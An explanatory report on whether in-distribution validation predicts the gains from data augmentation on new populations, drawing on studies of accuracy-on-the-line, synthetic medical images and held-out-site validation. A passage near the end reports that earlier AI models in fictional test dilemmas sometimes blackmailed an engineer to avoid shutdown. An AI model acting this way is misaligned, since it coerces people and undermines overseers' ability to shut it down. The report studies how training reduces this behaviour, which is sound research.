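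For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on Q that the line accounts for.

| P | Q | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A re-creation of the same dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | A re-creation of the same dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
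| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy on Q, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images only moved it along the line. The distance-based bounds of learning theory did not predict such regularity. Baek, Jiang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in how often pairs of models agree, which researchers can measure without labels.

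The linear relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy elsewhere did not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on in-distribution images scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² was 0.93, although the amount of noise was similar. A developer would have had trouble predicting which kind of noise would preserve the relation.

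### Models that tie on P

The spread at the new hospital is an example of underspecification, a term that Teney, Lin and colleagues use in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) and take from earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues. A training task is underspecified when many models fit P equally well but behave differently on Q. For example, one tumour detector might use the shape of the cells and another the colour of the stain. If both work at the original hospitals, validation there can't distinguish them. Teney and colleagues credit D'Amour and colleagues with showing that changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples, can produce a range of accuracies on Q.

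This complicates any comparison between a base and an augmented model. If retraining the base model with another seed would change its accuracy on Q by ten points, then a difference on Q between one base model and one augmented model may come from their seeds rather than the augmentation. To separate the two effects, developers would need several training runs of each version and labels from Q to score them.

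How common such cases are depends on the task. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, compared their accuracies on 172 pairs of image datasets, and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Value of a higher score on P |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art to sketches | Predicts a higher score on Q |
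| Vertical line | Sketches to photographs | Models tie on P and differ on Q |
| Flat line near zero | Infographics to quick drawings | No model works on Q |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera to another | Little or none |

Wenzel and colleagues report that a rising line between scores on P and scores on Q is not typical. When models tied on P, their ranking on Q seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. This counts against the idea that some designs are more robust in general and that the test on P was too easy to reveal it.

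They never saw a falling line, in which models that did better on P did systematically worse on Q. They therefore still advise practitioners to maximise accuracy on P, which predicted accuracy on Q better than any other measure taken on P. Accuracy on a further dataset from outside P predicted it better still. The advice is reasonable for someone who must choose among many models and has no other information, but a developer can't use it to work out whether their own task belongs to the first row of the table or to one of the other three.

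### Models that do better on P and worse on Q

Teney and colleagues looked for the missing pattern, in which accuracy elsewhere falls as accuracy on P rises, and found it in Camelyon17, one of the datasets Wenzel and colleagues had used. They started from ten copies of an image network, each trained from a different seed, and retrained only the last layer of each. By varying the retraining seed and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), they produced 1,000 models. In nearly all ten networks, more epochs brought slightly higher accuracy on P and lower accuracy at the new hospital. They trained another 24,000 models with a method that pushes each one to rely on different features of the images. These models covered a wider range of scores and showed the pattern more clearly. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy on P up to a point, and then fell.

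Their theory distinguishes spurious features from invariant ones, which have the same relation to the label everywhere. They prove that, in linear regression, adding a spurious feature lowers a model's loss on P but can raise its loss on Q if the feature's reliability changes enough. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

1. A hospital predicts the severity of a disease, y, from a blood marker, x. The marker misses part of the severity, so y = x + ε, where ε has variance 1. Predicting y from x alone gives an average squared error of 1 in P and in Q.
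2. The developer adds a second input, a nurse's rating, s = y + αη, where η is random error with variance 1 and α measures how noisy the ratings are. In P, the nurses are specialists and α is 1.
3. The best linear prediction in P weights the two inputs equally, (x + s)/2. Its error is (ε − αη)/2, and its average squared error is (1 + α²)/4.
4. In P this equals 0.5, so the new input halves the loss. If less experienced nurses work in Q and α is 3, the loss there is 2.5, which is two and a half times what it was without the ratings.

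The new input helps on Q only while α is below √3, or about 1.7, and the data from P cannot show what α will be in Q. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) concludes similarly that, in a broader class of regression problems, learning a spurious feature can reduce the loss on P but does not have the same benefit once the feature is independent of the real signal.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the falling line because of the models they compared. Those researchers usually varied the architecture, but different architectures often learn much the same features. Many also trained every model for a fixed number of epochs or kept only those with the best scores on P, which leaves out the models that trade some accuracy on P for accuracy on Q. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs from their own Camelyon17 results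 and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, but the evidence is mixed. In one, where models sort research abstracts by subject, the models that did best on papers from the original period were not the best on papers from another period. The methods compared there included mixup, which augments data by blending pairs of training examples. For two other datasets, the score for Q was accuracy on the worst-served group, and a model can do worse for one group while doing better on average. One of these two is also artificial. It pairs birds with backgrounds, and the link between them is reversed in the test data. In the fourth, a set of yearbook portraits, the trade-off was small and appeared only among the most accurate models.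 The exception was a set of hospital records used to predict readmission, where scores on P and Q mostly rose together and giving the two classes equal weight in training improved both. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can show a rising line simply because its version of Q contains no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw, so researchers can't use them to judge whether a method protects against spurious correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and prove that the line disappears when those conditions hold. In the final version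 of the paper, they report that most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line. They recommend building benchmarks from events that change the correlations naturally, such as a pandemic.

This weakens the inference that the line will hold in a particular clinic because it is common in benchmarks, but it does not show that the line will fail there. Datasets selected because they lack the line are no better evidence than the older benchmarks of how often it is absent from real deployments, and some real shifts are as harmless as the benchmarks suggest.

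A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to separate chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one. They used images from four collections as P and a fifth as Q. Accuracy on P and accuracy on all 71,433 images from Q had a correlation of 0.86. An optimisation procedure then searched Q for images on which the relation was reversed, and found 55,000 (77%) on which the correlation was −0.60.

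Both figures can be true because accuracy on the remaining 23% varies more between models. For overall accuracy to rise with accuracy on P, accuracy on those images must rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the other 77%. A clinic whose patients mostly resembled the 77% would be better off with a model that scored lower on P, much as the general practice in the two-group example would be better off without augmentation.

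Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for these subsets deliberately, so the size of a subset doesn't indicate how often deployment reverses a ranking. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images. Wrong labels could explain part of the effect, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. But the researchers chose the images using one set of models and confirmed the pattern on others, and neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images showed the same reversal.

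Wenzel and colleagues raised the standing objection to this kind of evidence in an earlier paper. They accept that trade-offs between P and Q may exist but suspect that they are uncommon in test sets not chosen adversarially, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from test sets built to make models fail. This objection applies less to Teney and colleagues' result on Camelyon17, because the target there was simply another hospital.

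### From many models to one change

Even a very tight line does not guarantee that a small gain keeps its sign. Consider a set of models whose transformed accuracies on P have a standard deviation s of 0.5. If the average model scores 84%, about two thirds of them score between 69% and 93%. Suppose that each model also lies slightly above or below the line, by a normally distributed amount that is independent of the others. If one model beats another by g on P, measured on the transformed scale, the probability that it also wins on Q is

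Φ( (g/s) / √(2(1 − R²)/R²) ).

| Difference on P | R² = 0.995 | R² = 0.98 | R² = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% against 90.5% | 72% | 61% | 54% |
| 90% against 92% | 99% | 89% | 68% |
| 90% against 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |

The line fitted to in-distribution scores and scores elsewhere almost always ranks a strong model above a weak one, but it is little better than chance at ranking two models half a point apart. R² is high partly because researchers include very bad models as well as very good ones, which developers can usually tell apart without the line.

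The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic for two versions of one model. If both lie above the line by the same amount, the deviations cancel and the gain on P carries over. Miller and colleagues saw roughly this when they varied only the number of training images from P. Bootstrapped augmentation might behave the same way if it works purely as a substitute for more data from P. Augmentation that changes which features the model uses might not, and Miller and colleagues' theory of the line helps explain why.

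In their theory, two equally common classes are centred at μ and −μ in a space with d measurements, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In Q, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, the accuracies satisfy

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (β/γσ) × (θ · Δ).

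The first term on the right is the line and the second is the model's deviation from it. In a space with many dimensions, almost any direction chosen without knowledge of Δ is nearly perpendicular to it, so θ · Δ is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 measurements that is about 0.003, and the models lie very close to the line. Subtracting the equation for the base model from the one for the augmented model gives, on the transformed scale,

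gain on Q = (α/γ) × (gain on P) + (β/γσ) × (θ_aug − θ_base) · Δ.

The last term is negligible if augmentation changes the weights in a way that is unrelated to the shift. But developers often choose synthetic or transformed examples because they vary the lighting, the scanner or the mix of patients, and populations differ in these ways too. With the values from an illustration by Miller and colleagues (α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1) and σ = 1, a gain on P from 90% to 90.5% would by itself add about 0.02 to the transformed score on Q. If the base model's weights are perpendicular to Δ, augmentation that tilts them about 2.3 degrees away from Δ cancels that gain, and a larger tilt makes the augmented model worse on Q than the base model. A tilt towards Δ would make it better on Q than expected from its score on P. Miller and colleagues note that pre-training can have this favourable effect, because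 data from another source can contain information about the shift and lift a model above the line.

Several of the models that kept most of their accuracy on unfamiliar images in the early 2020s had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) compares published image classifiers, including two with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 85.7% and 85.2%. The one trained on 6.6 billion captioned images kept 97% of its accuracy under natural shifts, and the other kept 66%. The two models also differ in other ways, but *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) isolates the effect of the training data. It found that CLIP, a well-known model trained on captioned images, lost most of its advantage when it was trained only on natural photographs, or only on drawings and other renditions, and then tested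 on the kind of image left out.

The same change to the data can also help on one target and hurt on another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two models that answer questions about images, gradually replacing ordinary training images with ones that contain misleading cues. As the share of misleading images rose, both models became more accurate on new images with misleading cues, including kinds of cue they had not trained on, but less accurate on images without such cues. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common misleading cues are in Q.

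The evidence on standard image augmentation is more encouraging. Wenzel and colleagues compared networks fine-tuned with and without two common recipes for random image augmentation. Augmentation generally raised accuracy, more so on Q than on P, and tended to help more when training data were scarce. These results are averages over many tasks, so augmentation may have lowered accuracy on some of them. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation considerably reduced the spread of scores at the new hospital but did not eliminate it. In both studies, augmentation changed the relation between the two scores, mostly for the better.

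### Whether gains from tuning survive a shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) comes closer to the developer's question because it tracks individual changes to individual models. The models predict a range, instead of a single number, for quantities such as the strength of a concrete mix or the remaining life of a jet engine. The ranges are meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The models were tuned using the Winkler score, which is the width of the range plus a heavy penalty when the true value falls outside it.

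They tuned each model's settings using only data from P and kept the settings that scored best on a validation set. The default settings were always among the candidates, so the tuned version could never score worse than the default on that set. They then tested both versions at three levels of shift.

- With no shift, the test cases came from P.
- Under soft shift, the target cases came mostly from one end of a range, such as older concrete, but for most datasets P still covered the whole range.
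- Under hard shift, the target had little or no representation in P. Five datasets required extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any in the training data. The other two involved a new kind of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

Eight tuned methods, seven datasets and five repetitions gave 280 comparisons at each level.

| | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
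| Rank correlation between gain on validation and gain on test | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Tuned version beat the default on test | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Under hard shift, the size of the gain on validation was almost useless for predicting the gain on the target, and the tuned version won about half the time. Some of the remaining cases were ties because tuning kept the default settings. But averaging hides large effects in both directions. For one method, tuning replaced the default kernel, a setting that governs how predictions behave far from the training data. This made the Winkler score 419% worse on a dataset about ship engines and 60% better on one about heating buildings. Developers could not have predicted either result using data from P, which contained no cases from the region where the kernels differed most.

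Even when P and Q were the same, the tuned version beat the default on test in only 59% of comparisons. Some of the remaining comparisons were also ties, but chance alone could have reversed some gains, because many were small and some datasets had only a few hundred cases. Soft shift did not lower this percentage, which supports relying on in-distribution validation when P covers all the conditions found in Q and only their proportions differ moderately.

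The benchmark tested tuning, not augmentation, and its seven engineering datasets can't be used to estimate a success rate for hospitals. The 280 comparisons are also not independent, because they share datasets. Under hard shift, augmentation could do better than tuning if its source is informative about the target, or worse if its generator is faulty. To find out which happens, researchers have to train models with and without the added data and test both on a population that the developer's data did not cover.

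## Experiments testing augmented models on new populations

Some researchers have made this comparison with labelled data from the new population, and most of their results favour augmentation. But they sometimes also used labels from outside P to choose their models, and the gains varied widely between targets.

### Synthetic images in three medical tasks

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained classifiers for three medical tasks with and without synthetic images, then tested them on patients from other places.

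1. Train a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into images, on labelled images from P and on any unlabelled images available. Each labelled image comes with its diagnosis, and sometimes with an attribute such as the patient's sex or the hospital. Unlabelled images have a blank in place of the diagnosis.
2. Generate new images with the attribute spread evenly, for example as many men as women, but with each diagnosis as common as in the original data.
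3. Mix the synthetic images with the real labelled ones, in a proportion found by trial, and train the classifier on the mixture.

The reasoning behind the second step starts from a way of splitting up the data. If x is an image, y the diagnosis and a the attribute, then

p(x, y, a) = p(x | y, a) × p(y, a).

Ktena and colleagues assume that the first factor, what a given disease looks like in a given group, is the same in both populations and that only the second factor changes. A good generator captures the first factor, and the developer can then choose the second. In one version of their skin dataset, they kept 8,972 training cases from women and 115 from men, so men made up 1.3% of the real data. If synthetic images split evenly by sex make up three quarters of the training set, the share of men rises to about 38%, compared with 53% in their Australian target data. The assumption suits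 subpopulation shift, but not a new hospital whose images look unlike any in the training data.

| | Pathology | Chest X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect tumour cells in lymph-node tissue | Detect five conditions | Tell apart 27 conditions |
| Labelled training data (P) | 302,436 images from three hospitals | 201,055 X-rays from one collection | Photographs from Hawaii and California |
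| Target (Q) | 85,054 images from another hospital | 17,723 X-rays from another collection | 6,639 photographs from Australia |
| Unlabelled target images seen by the generator | None | None | Yes |
| Synthetic share of training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Reported gain on Q | 7.7 points in accuracy | 5.2% in average AUC | 63.5% in high-risk sensitivity |

The chest X-ray result is the cleanest test of bootstrapped augmentation, since the generator learned only from the development collection. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC rose by 5.2% on average, but the gain varied widely by condition. It was 21.1% for an enlarged heart, while synthetic images barely helped on the target for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The gap in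 AUC between men and women also shrank by 44.6%. Ktena and colleagues describe their generators as a form of regularisation, which could also help at another institution.

For the skin images, high-risk sensitivity is the share of patients with dangerous conditions, such as melanoma, whose images the model correctly identifies. It rose by 27.3% on held-out American patients and by 63.5% on the Australian ones, but these are relative increases. A rise from 30% to 49%, for example, would be a gain of about 63%. Both reported increases come from the version of the training data with 115 men, which the researchers had made lopsided on purpose. They mention a minor decline in performance from adding generated images when the training data included up to about 1,150 men, and suggest that the base model had been exploiting spurious correlations that were useful on P.

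The preprint (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023) gives the same chest and skin figures as the journal version, but it counts hives as a fourth high-risk condition, while the journal version lists only three. Dropping a condition would normally change the percentages, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong.

For pathology, the preprint reports a gain of 7.7 percentage points over a model trained without augmentation. The journal version reports a relative improvement of 48.5% over that baseline, and of 3.2% over a model trained with ordinary colour augmentation. The 7.7-point and 48.5% figures can't both describe accuracy gains over the same baseline. If they did, the baseline would have scored about 16%, while guessing scores 50% because half of the test images contain tumours. Perhaps 48.5% is the fall in the error rate, from about 15.9% to 8.2%, or the two versions used different baselines.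 Either way, colour augmentation alone accounts for most of the gain, and the synthetic images added about three points at most.

### What a developer without target labels could have copied

The pathology experiment used labels from outside P to choose models. Its dataset, Camelyon17, covers five hospitals. Three supplied the training data, one was the target, and the fifth supplied 34,904 labelled images for validation. Ktena and colleagues chose their models by accuracy at this fifth hospital, which showed how each model performed on unfamiliar tissue stains. A developer with data from only the three training hospitals could not have checked this.

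The advantage of using an outside hospital to select models may have been small. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach on Camelyon17 with selection on held-out images from P. Using the outside hospital gave slightly better results, and the ranking of methods was similar. On photographs from wildlife cameras, selection on P gave the best results.

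Ktena and colleagues tuned the share of synthetic images for the chest and skin tasks on "the validation set", but don't specify which population it came from. They state that they used no labelled target images in training, which suggests that the set came from P. If so, a developer could have chosen the same mixtures without labelled target images. The skin experiment also requires unlabelled photographs from the target population, which a developer can often collect.

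The choice of which version to use is harder to copy. In pathology, the researchers tried generators with and without the hospital's identity as a condition, and used each with and without colour augmentation. They highlight the gain from the combination that generalised best. A developer with no test data would have had to choose without seeing those scores, and might have chosen a worse combination. Selecting the best combination by its score also biases that score upward.

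### One augmentation on three populations

The skin experiment also tested RandAugment, a standard method that applies randomly chosen transformations, such as rotations and contrast changes, to the real images. Used alone, it raised high-risk sensitivity for the American patients but not for the Australian ones. A developer who relied on in-distribution validation would have adopted it, even though it did not reduce the most important errors, missed high-risk cases, among the Australian patients.

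RandAugment did improve performance on Ktena and colleagues' second target, a set of photographs from Colombia. The mix of diagnoses there resembled that in the American data, whereas the Australian images were mostly of high-risk conditions. The result also depended on which mistakes counted, since RandAugment consistently beat the baseline when judged by accuracy over all 27 conditions.

Developers can measure how similarly a model represents images from two populations without labels, but this measure is evidently not enough to detect such a failure. Ktena and colleagues found that synthetic images brought the populations closer together than simple transformations did, by 18.6% on average, and they offer this as part of the explanation for the better results on new populations. But RandAugment brought every pair of populations closer still and did not raise high-risk sensitivity in Australia,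 so choosing by similarity would have favored the wrong augmentation there.

The training set succeeded even though many of its synthetic skin images were not realistic enough to be useful to an expert. Dermatologists found only half of the synthetic images they rated good enough to diagnose. On those, their first diagnosis was right 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% that other dermatologists achieved on real photographs, so the generator had captured recognisable diseases.

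### No augmentation that always helps

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models using 19 methods on six image datasets: four of simple objects, plus Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. In one experiment, they tested each of RandAugment's transformations separately on target images with features absent from the training data, such as a new colour, viewing angle or hospital. No transformation helped in every case. For example, inverting the colours improved accuracy on two of the object datasets but reduced it on the other two and on the wildlife photographs.

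Wiles and colleagues explain this by what augmentation teaches. Training on recoloured shapes teaches a model to ignore colour, which is useful if colours differ in Q and are unrelated to the label. If the transformation doesn't resemble any real variation, the model may waste capacity on learning to ignore it. The task also matters. On one dataset, models struggled to recognise shapes in an unseen colour, but every method scored almost perfectly when the task was to recognise colours on an unseen shape.

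The amount of training data also changed the results. When Wiles and colleagues shrank the training set, recipes such as RandAugment performed poorly, while pre-training and learned augmentation still performed well. Wenzel and colleagues, by contrast, had found that standard augmentation helped more when data were scarce. All of their networks were pre-trained, while most of those in the Wiles study were not, which may explain the difference. The disagreement is a problem for developers who use augmentation because they have little data.

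Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone. They advise using transformations that match a known difference between the training data and the target population. Developers can follow this advice only if they know something about that population, and the paper leaves open how to choose the transformations without trying them all.

### The disagreement over colour

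Two papers that share several authors appear to contradict each other about colour augmentation on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues report that colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours, harms performance. Ktena and colleagues found that colour augmentation helped a great deal at the same target hospital. The second result is easier to explain, because a model that has learned to ignore shades of pink and purple should cope better with a new hospital's stain.

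The two papers tested different colour augmentations. The harm in the Wiles study comes from a single RandAugment operation named "color". As usually implemented, it strengthens or weakens an image's colours without changing their hue. Ktena and colleagues varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue together. If the new hospital's stain differs mainly in hue, only the augmentation used by Ktena and colleagues would cover the difference.

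The studies also used different baselines. Wiles and colleagues plotted each operation's result as a deviation from the mean, so an operation that did worse than the others can appear harmful even if it was no worse than leaving the images alone. Ktena and colleagues compared colour augmentation with no augmentation.

Other results in the Wiles study also count against a general warning about colour augmentation. Augmentation was among the best approaches on Camelyon17, and one of the recipes tested there combined random cropping with colour jitter. The benefit may have come from cropping, so this does not prove that colour jitter helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing colours is always harmful on these images. The most likely explanation is that "colour augmentation" covers several transformations with different effects. To interpret a claim that it works or doesn't,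 a developer needs to know which colours changed, by how much and compared with what.

### Synthetic X-rays at four other institutions

More recent generators allow finer control. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) describes RoentGen-v2, which produces a chest X-ray from a written description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. The researchers built it by further training Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on about 67,000 X-rays and reports from one hospital in Boston. For each report, they then requested an image for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. After automatic checks, 565,154 synthetic X-rays remained.

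They tried both mixing the images with the real X-rays and synthetic pre-training, in which the classifier learns first from synthetic images alone and then from real ones. They tested the models on more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions, including the Boston hospital. The table shows the average AUROC across the conditions the models had to detect.

| Test data | Real images only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic pre-training |
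|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston, P) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

In-distribution validation would have misled a developer about mixing. Adding the images hardly changed the score on P, so the developer would have seen no reason to add them, but it raised AUROC by 0.030 to 0.035 on three of the four outside datasets. It made no measurable difference on VinDr, and the developer could not have predicted that exception from the score on P. In-distribution validation can evidently lead a developer to reject a useful augmentation, as well as to accept one that doesn't help.

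The score on P correctly indicated that synthetic pre-training would help at the other institutions. It was the best strategy in Boston and also had the highest score at each of the other institutions, although its lead over mixing on CheXpert was negligible. The gain was 0.026 on P and 0.032 to 0.065 elsewhere. Initialization may also have affected these results, because the pre-trained model started from scratch and the other models started from weights learned on ordinary photographs.

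A developer could have copied most of this procedure without target labels. The possible exception is the use of classifiers that other researchers had already trained on real X-rays. Moroianu and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training the generator and to discard images that did not match the requested age, sex or race. If those classifiers had been trained on any of the outside collections, some information about the targets could have reached the synthetic data.

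The results for separate patient groups were mostly good, though less uniform than the averages. Synthetic pre-training narrowed the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served groups on most of the outside data, but on PadChest the gap between groups defined by sex and age widened from 0.295 to 0.315. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing a model's reliance on demographic shortcuts can narrow the gaps on P, but that this fairness does not carry over to shifted data, which is a reason to check the gaps at each new site.

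Which source of synthetic images works better can also depend on the target. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) compared RoentGen-v2 with general-purpose generators as a source of training data for recognising pneumonia. The two sources gave similar results on one outside collection of 5,856 X-rays, but RoentGen-v2 did better on another of 14,863. The model that the researchers chose for these outside tests had an AUROC of 0.994 on their internal data, which is so close to perfect that it leaves almost no room to tell which source is better.

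A synthetic dataset can be large and visually varied but still not cover what is missing from the real data. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) warns that synthetic X-rays may add visual variety without adding new combinations of clinical findings. RoentGen-v2 shows a related limit. Its training data included only 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients, and it produced far fewer acceptable images for them than for the other three groups.

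### Synthetic data against plain oversampling

A developer with too few cases from some group can simply repeat the real ones instead of generating synthetic ones. Equalising the sexes in the lopsided skin dataset would mean using each man's case about 78 times. Synthetic data should do better than repetition only if it adds useful variety. Studies that compare augmentation with leaving the data alone can't show whether it does, because balancing the groups might produce the gain by itself.

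In Ktena and colleagues' skin experiment, oversampling improved performance a little and slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes. Synthetic images did much more, especially on the Australian patients. But the image generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian and Colombian photographs, which were not used to train the oversampled model. The comparison therefore favours external augmentation and provides little evidence about bootstrapped data. Moroianu and colleagues balanced their synthetic patients by sex and race, but none of the four training strategies they compared repeated real X-rays from the smaller groups.

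The Wiles study comes closer to a fair test because its standard training procedure already oversampled rare cases. Wiles and colleagues tested a generator against this baseline. The generator learned only from the training images and their recorded attributes, and it redraws an image with a different attribute, such as another hospital's stain, while keeping the label.

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" tested augmentation with a generator on training data in which an attribute, such as the hospital, was almost perfectly linked to the label. In its version of Camelyon17, nearly all the images with tumours came from two hospitals and nearly all the images without tumours came from the other three, so a model could succeed by recognising the stain. Oversampling only repeats the few exceptions, whereas the generator can break the link by redrawing every tumour image in the stain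 of a hospital that supplied almost none. Across the six datasets, the generator was consistently the best of the 19 methods when the attribute and label were linked in this way. When groups were merely rare or absent, it could still help, but less than pre-training did.

These models were also selected on data from P, so a developer could repeat the procedure without target labels. But the developer would need to know which attribute was misleading and have a record of it for each image. The synthetic images depend on this information, which may also explain why the result is so much better than the one Hassanat and colleagues found for tables of patient data. Most generators there had no comparable information and barely improved on simple reweighting. The target was also favourable, because Wiles and colleagues built it so that the attribute and the label were unrelated.

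Studies that change several things at once are harder to interpret. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, from April 2026, combines augmentation by a diffusion model with a second technique meant to make the predictor rely on causal relations that stay the same across settings. An improvement in such a system is evidence that the synthetic records help only if a version without them does worse on the new population.

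### Added training data for a language model

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they write or generate examples of good behaviour and add them to the training data. They can test the model in a few invented situations, but people will use it in many others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They started from a test that presents models with fictional dilemmas, in which earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

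Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Some less similar data generalised better. In one dataset, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself is never under threat. Training on these conversations reduced the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that training on good responses to test-like cases lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%. It also reports that about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the advice data achieved the same gain on the original test as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The difference between the two datasets appeared only in the audits.

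This result suggests that using a test as a template for training data is risky, because a model can learn the features of the test cases instead of the behaviour they were meant to measure. Its score is then a weaker guide to its behaviour in other situations. The result does not show that dissimilar data are always better, since Kutasov and colleagues compared particular datasets on one company's models. Their audits also used artificial situations, which may differ from real use.

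The effect of added data can also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different statements of how a model should behave. Two of the models then received identical further training on good behaviour, but generalised to different values. A dataset that helped one model may therefore have a different effect on another base model.

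### From the tested targets to another one

The two main sets of medical experiments, by Ktena and colleagues and by Moroianu and colleagues, each compare augmented and base models on four targets. Average performance did not clearly fall on any of the eight when the researchers added synthetic images. This is evidence that such augmentation often helps, but eight is a small number. If augmentation harms a share h of all possible targets and these eight were independent random picks, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − h)⁸, which is above 5% for any h below 31%. The results are therefore consistent with augmentation doing harm on three targets in ten.

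More than 137,000 test X-rays give precise measurements at five institutions, but a developer's own hospital is not one of them. The eight targets are also not independent or randomly chosen. Both studies used the NIH collection as a target, and CheXpert supplied the training data in one study and was a target in the other. All but the skin datasets are public collections, which come from institutions able to assemble and release large numbers of images. A small clinic may differ from all of them in the same direction.

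Selective publication could make the record look even better. If the effect of augmentation on accuracy in a new population averages zero and varies between projects with a standard deviation of three points, and teams publish only when they see a gain, the published gains will average about 2.4 points. Repeating the published experiments would not reveal this selection, since each result could be correct for its own target population.

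The size of this effect on augmentation research is unknown. Ktena and colleagues cite a finding that only 24% of published studies tested their algorithms on outside patients or compared the results with those of clinicians. That figure does not show how many researchers ran such a check and left a bad result unpublished. Some disappointing results are published, such as the lack of any gain from mixing on VinDr and the wider gap between groups on PadChest, but in papers whose main result is a success.

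Wiles and colleagues were comparing existing methods, so they had less reason to favour augmentation than researchers introducing a new augmentation method, and they report more failures. Publication bias could explain the difference, but so could inventors tuning their own methods more carefully, or the comparison covering a wider variety of shifts. Under any of these explanations, the typical gain in papers that introduce a method is probably larger than a developer should expect on a new population.

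## Using held-out sites and other datasets as stand-ins

A developer with data from several places can run a small version of these experiments without data from the target population. They hold out the data from one place and use it as a stand-in test set to check whether augmentation helps there. A public dataset from elsewhere can serve the same purpose.

### Four hospitals and a fifth

Suppose a developer has labelled records from hospitals A, B, C and D and plans to deploy a model in hospital E. Leave-one-domain-out validation treats each hospital as a domain, a set of data with its own conditions, and has four steps.

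1. Set hospital A aside. Fit the generator to the records from B, C and D, and train a base model and an augmented model for those three hospitals.
2. Score both models on hospital A and record the difference in loss.
3. Repeat with B, C and D set aside in turn, which gives four differences.
4. Average the differences. If augmentation lowered the loss, train the final augmented model on all four hospitals.

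The generator must also be trained without records from A, the hidden hospital. Otherwise, the synthetic patients would carry information about A into the training set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the general rule that every step that learns from data must exclude the cases used for scoring.

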